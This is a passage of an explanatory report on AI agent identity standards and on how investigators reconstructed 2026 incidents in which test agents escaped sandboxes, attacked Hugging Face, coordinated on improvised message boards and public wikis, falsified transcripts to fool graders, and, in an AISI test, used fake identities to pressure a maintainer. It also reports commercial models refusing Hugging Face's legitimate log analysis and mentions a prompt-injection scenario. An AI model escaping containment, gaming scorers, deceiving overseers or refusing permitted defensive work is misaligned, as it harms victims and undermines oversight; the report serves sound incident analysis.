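Some of what the three papers proposed now exists, often within single products. Claude Code and Codex record which agent started which, much like the proposed ancestor links, but websites their subagents visit don't normally receive this information. The Agent2Agent protocol has agent cards, but they don't show who is using a particular instance. Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, reports on an Nvidia platform that combines software controls on agents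 with optional hardware monitoring.

Some of the clearest examples of schemes that work between companies are in payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Visa protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a signed "mandate" ties the user's authorisation to the contents of one transaction. A mandate gives a merchant good evidence of what the user approved, even if the merchant can't tell which of several subagents placed the order.

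There is little evidence yet on how well such schemes work. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to assess whether they would be effective or practical at scale. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quoted Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, as saying the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing AI agents' identities.

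### NIST and the IETF

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still preparing its main project on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes to demonstrate how companies could apply existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, to agents. It asks the public whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task, how to handle delegation, and how to tie an agent's actions to human authorisation so that nobody can later deny them. The project would begin with agents inside companies and exclude agents from untrusted outside sources.

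*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November, reports that NIST received over 600 formal responses and still calls the project "planned". In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Its staff have also started a series of blog posts on agents, including Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October.

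The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards for the internet, including OAuth. Anyone can submit a draft, and most drafts have no official standing. The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted one draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). Its authors work for companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta. It treats agents as workloads and applies existing standards to them rather than inventing a protocol. By September, a group draft, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, had replaced the original, which was meant to become an informational document and so would not have bound anyone.

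Other drafts propose fixes for the delegation chain in token exchange. The 2020 standard does not define how to preserve and validate a chain over several exchanges, according to an April draft from the IETF (2026). Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, offer six versions of a solution, which differ partly in whether a service sees every actor, a selection or only the current one. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to describe actors and their types, and Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combines several OAuth extensions. Because these proposals overlap, a company that builds a chain format today may have to replace it. In April, *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format with a delegation chain that a recipient could verify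 cryptographically.

### The cost of 10,000 identities a day

NHI Mgmt Group's *What breaks when an agent spawns subagents without chain-level identity tracking?* (2026) warns that tracking delegation chains adds delay and engineering work, but gives no figures. Dantuluri and Sundi measured about 5.4 microseconds for a token exchange and 2.6 for an access check. They ran their own small program on a laptop, so the figures exclude network delays, which would probably be much larger.

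Even so, the delay looks small for most agents. If an exchange over a network took 50 milliseconds, it would add less than 0.1% to a 90-second run. A company with 10,000 such runs a day would have about 35 valid five-minute tokens at any moment. If each identity record took up a kilobyte, a day's records would total 10 MB.

Setting up the system is likely to take more work than running it. Engineers have to give each agent a separate identity, make every service accept the tokens, and change the logs to keep the `act` field. Cancelling tokens is slow compared with the life of a subagent. Artis's design can spread a cancellation in under 30 seconds, but a 90-second agent could do up to a third of its work in that time.

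### What identifiers reveal about users

Chan, Kolt and colleagues compare IDs to the cookies that track people across websites. A long-lived ID could reveal a user's habits even without containing a name, and a leaked database connecting IDs to accounts would expose everyone in it. Chan, Wei and colleagues add that attackers could use IDs to pick out valuable targets, and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

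They reply that linking an agent to a person doesn't require publishing the person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when there was a legal reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly in settings where agents can do a lot of harm, such as large payments. A new ID for every run also helps, because nobody can use it to follow activity from one day to the next. But that benefit disappears if every token names Ana in `sub`, so services outside the company might receive a pseudonym instead.

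### A valid credential and a bad decision

Suppose reviewer 17 deleted the text because it followed an instruction in a comment in the billing file. Attackers can plant such instructions in material that agents read, which is called *prompt injection*. Every token would be valid, and the chain would lead correctly from reviewer 17 to Ana, even though she had never seen the comment. The chain shows whose authority the agent used, but the investigator needs the transcript to find out why it acted.

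*Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that a key does not prove who is operating an agent or that the agent's code is unchanged. It proposes biometric checks on the operator and cryptographic proofs of which code ran. The proofs would expose a substituted program, but they would not have caught reviewer 17, whose code was unchanged when it followed the comment.

Dantuluri and Sundi accept that attackers may take over a model, and argue that this is the reason to enforce permissions outside it. A reviewer that can write only to `billing.py` can still ruin that file, but no others. In *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, a comment on the Kasselman draft, Bu (2026) suggests separating the component that plans from the one that uses the credential, so that a deceived planner still faces a narrower set of rules.

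Chan, Wei and colleagues argue that identity binding is useful even if the named person is not fully to blame, since the company or a manager who reviewed the agent's work may share the responsibility. Chan, Kolt and colleagues add that investigators should probably not treat an ID as sole or conclusive evidence, because a stolen ID could lead them to an innocent user.

### Agents that carry no identifier

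When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, no company is involved that could attach an ID. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest that important services could require IDs from AI systems or set stricter limits on those without one. A free service would issue IDs to people who run their own agents, which they compare to how Let's Encrypt made it easy for small websites to get security certificates. For large deployments, Chan, Ezell and colleagues would also involve the firms that supply the computing power.

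These measures depend on a service recognising that a visitor is an agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues concede that requiring IDs from all software might be infeasible and that puzzles meant to tell humans from machines are only a stopgap. An agent that logs in with an employee's account may look just like the employee.

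## What did investigators of the 2026 agent incidents manage to reconstruct?

In July 2026, agents that carried no identifier broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face soon had a log of more than 17,000 events but couldn't tell whose agents had caused them. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running them in a security test and did not know that they had attacked anyone. Both companies have since published detailed accounts, and so have outside researchers whom OpenAI invited to its offices.

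The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, in sandboxes that it meant to isolate from the internet. Some agents got out through an internal service that supplied software packages. They used another party's sandbox as a base and entered Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for material to help them cheat on the test. They took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

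The attackers were mostly parallel test runs, not subagents of one orchestrator. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of runs launched at tens of thousands or more. A family tree built from parent links would have been accurate but nearly useless, because it would have shown one launcher with tens of thousands of children. The agents cooperated through a message board they had improvised in the package service, so investigators had to work out who had written to whom.

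Many of the runs also lasted for days, far longer than a typical subagent. The case is still relevant to short-lived agents because the investigators had to count runs, date their actions and estimate what the records had missed. It offers little guidance on spawn calls and parent links, which hardly mattered in this case.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an "autonomous agent framework" and said the company did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face had detected the attack with software that uses a language model to separate real security alerts from noise. It then used AI agents to read the attacker's log.

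Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with commercial models, but they refused because it was full of real attack commands and the providers' filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face says that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that the credentials in the log never left the company.

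A longer timeline, which Willison (2026) called "extremely detailed", followed on 27 July. Schneier (2026) reprints its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

Much of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face. While stopping the intrusion, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox the agents had used as a base, then matched them to records from Hugging Face's own servers. Without the sandbox logs, they would have seen only the activity that reached their own systems.

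noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 recorded actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. According to OpenAI, the agents first got internal data out of a Hugging Face server early on 11 July. About 28% of the recorded actions came on 9 and 10 July, so the total includes a lot of preparation.

The log doesn't show how many agents there were either. A cluster is a group of actions, fewer than three on average, and one agent could produce many clusters. METR later counted about 700 agents in the attack, or about 25 recorded actions per agent. The agents' transcripts often came to millions of tokens, so the log probably covers only a small part of what they did.

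Hugging Face's July summary still refers to "the agent" throughout. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reported two agents, but those were two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, each of which powered many agent runs. The mistake is understandable, since one persistent agent and hundreds of cooperating ones can leave similar traces. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), based on files the agents left in public, could not distinguish between these cases.

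Hugging Face and METR also reached different conclusions about the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because many had already decided their tasks were impossible. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but the action log alone is consistent with both explanations.

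### How the two companies matched their records

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing. Its technical report, published on 26 August, describes these signs:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Late May | an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | the report mentions no response |
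| 27 June | a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | unusual activity after the package service failed, including signs that someone had taken administrator control | took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | unusual use of internal accounts | began stopping ExploitGym runs the same day |

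By the end of June, some OpenAI staff knew that agents were writing to each other. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response had still not grasped the message board's existence or importance. The necessary records existed, but the people who could have acted on them had not put them together.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, in which a model reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate after learning what to look for, so the estimate is weak evidence of how quickly the monitoring would catch something unfamiliar.

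Tracing activity to individual runs was hard because OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the package service, just as workloads in the nightly code check had shared one. OpenAI removed the package service credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but agents could still write to the rebuilt service. METR later had to use transcripts to identify which agents had written to it.

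The rebuilding also created a gap in the independent account. OpenAI says it preserved the old service's storage, but the new service started without the old messages. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch, so almost all of its evidence dates from 7 July or later.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to an account at an outside storage service where the agents had been keeping files. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face again.

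Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after finding that its attacker had taken them. Willison, who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

The matching credentials left some doubt, because two different attackers could have obtained them. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package service. These matches made coincidence very unlikely and connected the two companies' incidents, but they didn't show which agent run had taken which action.

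OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. A week earlier, Hugging Face had described the model involved as unknown, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI also had to find whatever was still running. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the main model's family were shut down. On 29 July, they found another *checkpoint* (a version of a model saved at one point in its training) from the same family that still had a little traffic, and shut it down.

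OpenAI does not connect this checkpoint to any harm. But its list was still incomplete for six days, even though the company owned the research environment and was urgently searching it for one family of models.

### Counting the agents

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment, although OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. METR says these cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

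The researchers worked mainly from two collections, one of which was a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries. About 1.05 million of those entries were pieces of fewer than 6,000 files, which agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post. METR put the real total at over 70,000 messages and files.

The other collection contained about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. OpenAI found most of them by searching the text of ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for a phrase that showed contact with the message board. The search matched 1,196 transcripts.

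METR concluded that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. For the second figure, an AI model read every transcript and flagged agents that had attacked Hugging Face or done clearly preparatory work, such as looking for leaked credentials. Presumably fewer agents got inside. But 700 could be too low, because the text search would have missed any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

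About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI withheld the exact number of runs it had launched, so outsiders can't calculate what share of them were involved in the attack.

OpenAI's analysis helps explain which agents joined. In its internal tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with very hard or impossible tasks were apparently much more likely to look for another way to pass.

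METR also reconstructed part of the chain of command. One agent, which had taken over the work of the board's founder, sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 17% to 48%. Parent links would not have shown this, because the coordinator had not started the agents it was directing.

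The agents chose their own names, which confused the researchers. The founder called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and its successor, which had the same task, chose a name that began the same way. Until their third visit, the researchers thought that "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a project.

On 13 July some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. METR found 19 identities that had published keys and had signed a little over 400 messages between them by the end of that day. Signatures can show that the same key holder wrote two messages, but not which run held the key.

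### How much the transcripts covered

The first transcripts that METR received were a poor sample. OpenAI had selected about 285 of them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To check the selection, METR took 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR found the transcripts for only three of those.

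OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them to the 285 selected transcripts and estimated, after allowing for missed matches, that those transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. An investigator with only those transcripts would have had no good way to discover that most of the activity was missing, because every transcript looked relevant. OpenAI could detect the gap because the message board also held messages from agents whose transcripts were missing.

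OpenAI then supplied the larger collection, and METR ran the test again with another random sample of 100.

| Result of the search | Messages |
| :- | :- |
| METR found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| METR found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| METR did not find the agent | 1 |

Some of the missing actions happened after a transcript stopped, and others happened during periods that a container reset had erased. A reset also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, and one agent noticed messages from itself that it did not remember sending.

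Agents in the collection wrote 99 of the 100 messages in the test, and METR estimates that they were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. But their transcripts contained the relevant action for only 93 of the messages, so METR estimates that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of the activity.

A result of 93 in a random sample of 100 is consistent with a true figure of about 86% to 97%. METR also used how long resets lasted and how often they happened to estimate that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity, which fits the first result reasonably well.

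The test has much the same limitation as capture-recapture. It starts from messages, so it can't reveal an agent that never posted, and it provides little information about what agents did between posts. Agents also communicated in other places, including outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the package service. METR found this estimate consistent with its own evidence but did not investigate it carefully.

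Both collections also came from OpenAI. Matching the transcripts to Hugging Face's log of 17,600 actions would be a stronger test, because Hugging Face gathered that log itself.

METR compiled a list of about 110,000 messages that agents appeared to read or write in their transcripts, but the board held just over 70,000 messages and files. Some of the extra messages were duplicates, but METR suspects that more of them were messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

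### Putting a time to each action

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct them. METR instead looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date or receiving a dated reply from a website. It then spaced the messages between consecutive readings evenly in time.

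Suppose an agent sees that it is 14:00 at message 200 and 14:10 at message 240. Message 220 is halfway between them, so its estimated time is 14:05. If the agent spent the first eight minutes waiting for one command to finish, the true time would be about 14:09.

METR tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours, and repeated this about 139,000 times. Half of the errors were under about 12 seconds, 90% were under about a minute, and 99.8% were under five minutes, but the largest was about nine hours. As METR acknowledges, the known times tend to be close together, so the test mostly covers the easy parts of a transcript.

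OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of them, METR had found clock readings in the transcripts, which were correct to within seconds. For the other ten it had estimates, which were correct to within a few minutes. That is encouraging, but even if a fifth of all the estimates were badly wrong, a sample of ten would include no bad ones about one time in ten.

METR's times for the main events can be compared with those in OpenAI's report, which METR had not seen before publication.

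| Event | METR | OpenAI |
| :- | :- | :- |
| An agent finds Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | about 09:40 | 09:41 |
| Agents first get internal data from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | about 04:40 | 04:38 |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | about 16:00 | 16:07 |

METR relied on the companies' earlier timelines for some technical details, so the agreement may not be fully independent. The accounts also differ on the first event, where METR says the agent found two working credentials and OpenAI counts 14.

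An error of a few minutes can change which agent seems to have acted first, even though it doesn't affect the overall order of a week's events. METR found three agents that appeared to have falsified parts of their transcripts earlier than the agent that announced the idea to the others, but it could not rule out that the estimated times were wrong.

METR also could not explain why a large group of agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. By early that morning, all eleven agents that its analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators had ended. METR thinks an outside process probably killed the group, since the agents had not discussed running out of budget together, but it had not examined the ends of those transcripts to confirm this. A log from the software that managed the runs would be the obvious place to look.

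The broad pattern of activity is better established. Hugging Face recorded the most actions on 11 July, the same day that messages on the board peaked, and the two companies' systems produced those records separately.

### Agents reading agents' transcripts

The 1,300 transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so METR gave most of the reading to agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and often managed large nested trees of subagents. The agents searched the whole collection twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to delete messages, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked selected passages themselves, but for three of the twelve searches they didn't have time to read much of the analysis.

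The reading agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted a malicious code change under a harmless-looking title, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

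Some totals also depended heavily on the wording of the search. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Looser searches, which also counted some other attempts to mislead the scorer, gave about 50%. When the reading agents searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, they returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

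METR had another reason to be cautious about GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, because it was one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Hugging Face avoided this problem by luck, because the commercial models refused its requests and it used GLM-5.2 instead.

METR's findings are therefore not all equally reliable. Its coverage estimate depends on whether a given message appears in a given transcript, which a person can check. Its conclusions about what the agents wanted, or how well they worked together, depend much more on summaries that other agents wrote.

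### Transcripts that agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries, such as a result that the command had not produced or a command other than the one that ran. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool an automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed at least one alteration that METR already knew about.

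OpenAI's report, published the same day, is more reassuring. It says that none of the tampering attempts OpenAI observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

The two statements are hard to reconcile, because METR found the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied as unredacted originals. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use different logs. OpenAI may also mean that no agent changed a log entry after the system had stored it. That would be consistent with METR's evidence, which includes many attempts to edit earlier entries but no successful ones up to 13 July. In that case the logging system kept its entries unchanged, but some of the results were already false when it stored them and would still mislead an investigator who relied on them.

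METR's report doesn't settle whether OpenAI's claims are true, because METR did not set out to check them. Falsification probably did little damage to this investigation, since the agents' preparations for falsifying an entry stayed visible in the transcripts. The best check on a doubtful entry would be a record from a machine the agent could not control.

The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the package service. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed. But it had no transcripts from the agents active on 19 July, so it could not check what they had done.

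### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had its own incident in late July, which was much easier to reconstruct. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a test in which agents tried to break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the model developers' filters against cyberattacks.

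On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's record within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved.

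AISI then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and human experts. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Seventeen came from runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a project maintainer into accepting its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

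| | Hugging Face incident | AISI incident |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Runs launched | tens of thousands or more | 122 |
| Runs involved | about 700 in the attack | 10 |
| From the first known harmful action to the operator's discovery | about nine days | up to about three days |
| Transcripts reviewed | about 1,300, mostly chosen by text search | all 122 |
| Main evidence | records at two companies | AISI's own records |
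| Did agents take control of the operator's systems? | yes | no |

AISI's biggest advantage was a complete and manageable list of runs. It didn't need to guess which transcripts were relevant or estimate how many it had missed, although the review could still have overlooked an action within a transcript. The list also let AISI calculate rates. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). These figures apply only to this test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task.

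AISI also had both the network alert and the transcripts, so its staff could trace a suspicious connection to the agent's transcript without help from another organisation. OpenAI and Hugging Face, by contrast, each had part of the evidence for several days before they compared it. There was less reason to doubt AISI's transcripts because its agents did not try to break out of their sandboxes or attack AISI's systems.

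The runs were not completely separate even here. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. A list of runs would not show that connection, but AISI had few enough transcripts to find it by reading them.

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so AISI warns against treating them as 19 incidents. After someone publicly challenged its proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The edits might have misled an investigator who had only the public pages, but AISI could read what the agent had done.

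Detection was the weaker part of AISI's response. AISI had no system for watching this test as it ran, so it was left to general network monitoring to catch the unsanctioned activity, which had started on 25 July. AISI is now reviewing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

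## What can outsiders learn from traces that agents leave in public?

People outside an AI company usually can't read its agents' transcripts, but agents that use the internet leave records on systems the company doesn't control. In September 2026, volunteers and small research groups used such records to uncover activity by OpenAI's agents that OpenAI had not announced.

| Trace | What it can show | Who can read it | What may be missing |
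| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Web server log | the address, time and page of each request | the website's owner, occasionally everyone | the real sender, if the request came through another service |
| Edit to a public page | the text, the time and the name the editor gave | everyone | pages that a moderator deleted |
| Shortened link | the address or data that someone packed into it | anyone who finds the link | links that nobody has found |
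| Package in a public code repository | the code, the account and the upload time | everyone, until the repository removes it | whether the code worked |
| Scan archive | web addresses that people or programs submitted for a safety check | everyone, if the scan was public | private scans |

These traces exist because the agents relied on public services. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that restrictions in OpenAI's test environment pushed the agents towards these services, and that attackers who build their own infrastructure leave fewer such traces. The methods below may therefore work less well against people who use agents for crime.

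### Rebuilding 80,000 payloads from shortened links

On 11 September, three people at the startup Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. They searched public scanning services for related activity and found a scan of about a dozen shortened links. Each link led to a page with a fragment of encoded text and the ID of the next link. The decoded fragments formed a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. Another chain of links mentioned OpenAI's internal package service.

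*Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), by Swarm traces and five co-authors, describes how they scanned millions of addresses to collect the shortener's links from the period of the attack, and wrote programs to follow the chains. Within two weeks they had decoded over 80,000 *payloads*, the scripts and other data that the agents had split into fragments. The agents had used hundreds of encodings, and some payloads were also encrypted with keys that appeared only in other chains.

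The team told Hugging Face on 21 September. The company confirmed that the payloads were duplicates of ones from its own investigation, and that it had already revoked the access keys they contained. It had known that the agents used link shorteners, but it hadn't known about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months. Because the payloads were duplicates, the company probably learned little about the attack from the list. Outsiders learned a good deal from it, including that the agents had searched Hugging Face's internal chat and tried to delete evidence.

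The match is strong evidence that the links were genuine, because it connects them to files that Hugging Face had collected separately. It doesn't show that every script ran or worked. Swarm traces uses only public information, calls its released dataset preliminary and says some pieces have not been decoded. The links also don't show how many agents created them. The paper refers to 700 agents, but that figure matches METR's count, which came from transcripts at OpenAI's offices.

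### 18,000 posts on an old German wiki

The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, started looking for other stray agents after the Hugging Face attack. Willison (2026) quotes their account of the search in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The group asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website an agent with read-only internet access might still be able to write to, then checked its suggestions.

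The search led to DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026), Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues report roughly 18,000 posts by agents, most on this wiki. The agents were working on timed research tasks and used the posts to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers believe these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

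The agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and reached DseWiki on 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. It stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July.

The agents' names were the most obvious clue to where they came from. Business Today (2026) reports that about half of the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link to OpenAI. TechSpot lists other evidence, including traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, page requests from ChatGPT and visits from internet addresses that OpenAI owns. Each sign would be weak alone, since anybody can choose a name or rent an Azure server, but together they made a good case for the link, which OpenAI soon confirmed.

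The wiki was also almost abandoned, with so few human editors that the researchers could assume nearly every recent edit came from an agent. The same 18,000 posts would be much harder to pick out on a busy site.

The researchers also used the wiki's public record of visitors' addresses to investigate OpenAI. Addresses related to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, the day before the agents stopped, and 33 of them visited on 26 June. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had found the message board and probably intervened. This is plausible, but the tasks could have ended for another reason, and the visits don't show what the visitors understood or whom they told. In early September, Reuters reported from unnamed sources, in a passage Willison quotes, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago".

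OpenAI confirmed the incident after the Reuters story and promised a framework for disclosing such events, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* reports that OpenAI also said it and others needed to be more transparent about unintended AI behaviour.

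Even this unusually full record has gaps. DseWiki saves only edits longer than 64 characters, and another wiki the agents used has a threshold of 100. The researchers rebuilt most of the pages that moderators had deleted, but a few are lost.

### Following the same habits to other sites

Once the wiki posts were public, other people could search for similar ones. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Within hours he was sharing new sites. By 10 September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), his group of volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and the volunteers hadn't tied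 most of the sites to any company.

This kind of search finds agents that resemble the ones already known, so it would miss an agent with an ordinary name and its own style. It could also flag a person who copied a phrase from the news.

Wiedermann-Möller also found likely agent activity on RubyGems, a public repository of code for the Ruby programming language. In May, RubyGems closed new registrations for four days to stop a flood of malicious packages. Security companies studied the packages at the time but couldn't understand their purpose, because the packages collected publicly available information from British local government websites.

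Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) argue in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* that OpenAI's agents uploaded the packages while doing research tasks like those on the wiki. That would explain the odd choice of target. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed "oai" as their author. Pangram, an AI-text detector, rated the packages the researchers tested as 100% AI-generated. That rating doesn't measure how often Pangram is right, and the researchers accept that it doesn't show which company's model wrote the packages. They don't know whether the agents' attempt to steal users' access keys succeeded.

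Scan archives extend the record further back. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, released tens of thousands of queries that agents had apparently sent through a scanning service. They have good evidence of agents from 6 March 2026, two months before the earliest activity on RubyGems, and weaker evidence from November 2025. They linked some of the activity to the wiki agents through shared targets, methods and timing. For example, thousands of requests used one technique, and these dropped off on the same day as the wiki posts did.

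Cable and colleagues found attempts to break into three public data providers, including an Australian government health website, but no sign that any had succeeded. They warned that private scans or other routes could hide a success. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Anyone relying only on the public scans could easily have underestimated what the agents did.

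A website's owner can investigate more thoroughly because it has the server logs. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its systems and reported the results on 5 October. It found unapproved edits, failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool and heavy traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026) links to the foundation's published list of edits. Even with its logs, the foundation said only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents.

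### How can a website recognise an agent?

Websites have four main kinds of evidence: the name a visitor declares, a digital signature, the network address and the visitor's behaviour.

A web request can include a *user-agent* name, a line of text that identifies the visiting software, such as a browser or crawler. Wikimedia has a policy on these names and wants companies that collect its content to follow it. But the visiting software supplies this name itself, so an agent can claim to be Chrome, and any script can claim to be a well-known company's agent.

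Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, prevents the second kind of deception with signatures:

1. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret.
2. Its software uses the private key to sign parts of each request, including the name of the website and an expiry time.
3. The website looks up the public key and checks the signature. A signature copied from a request to another site fails the check.

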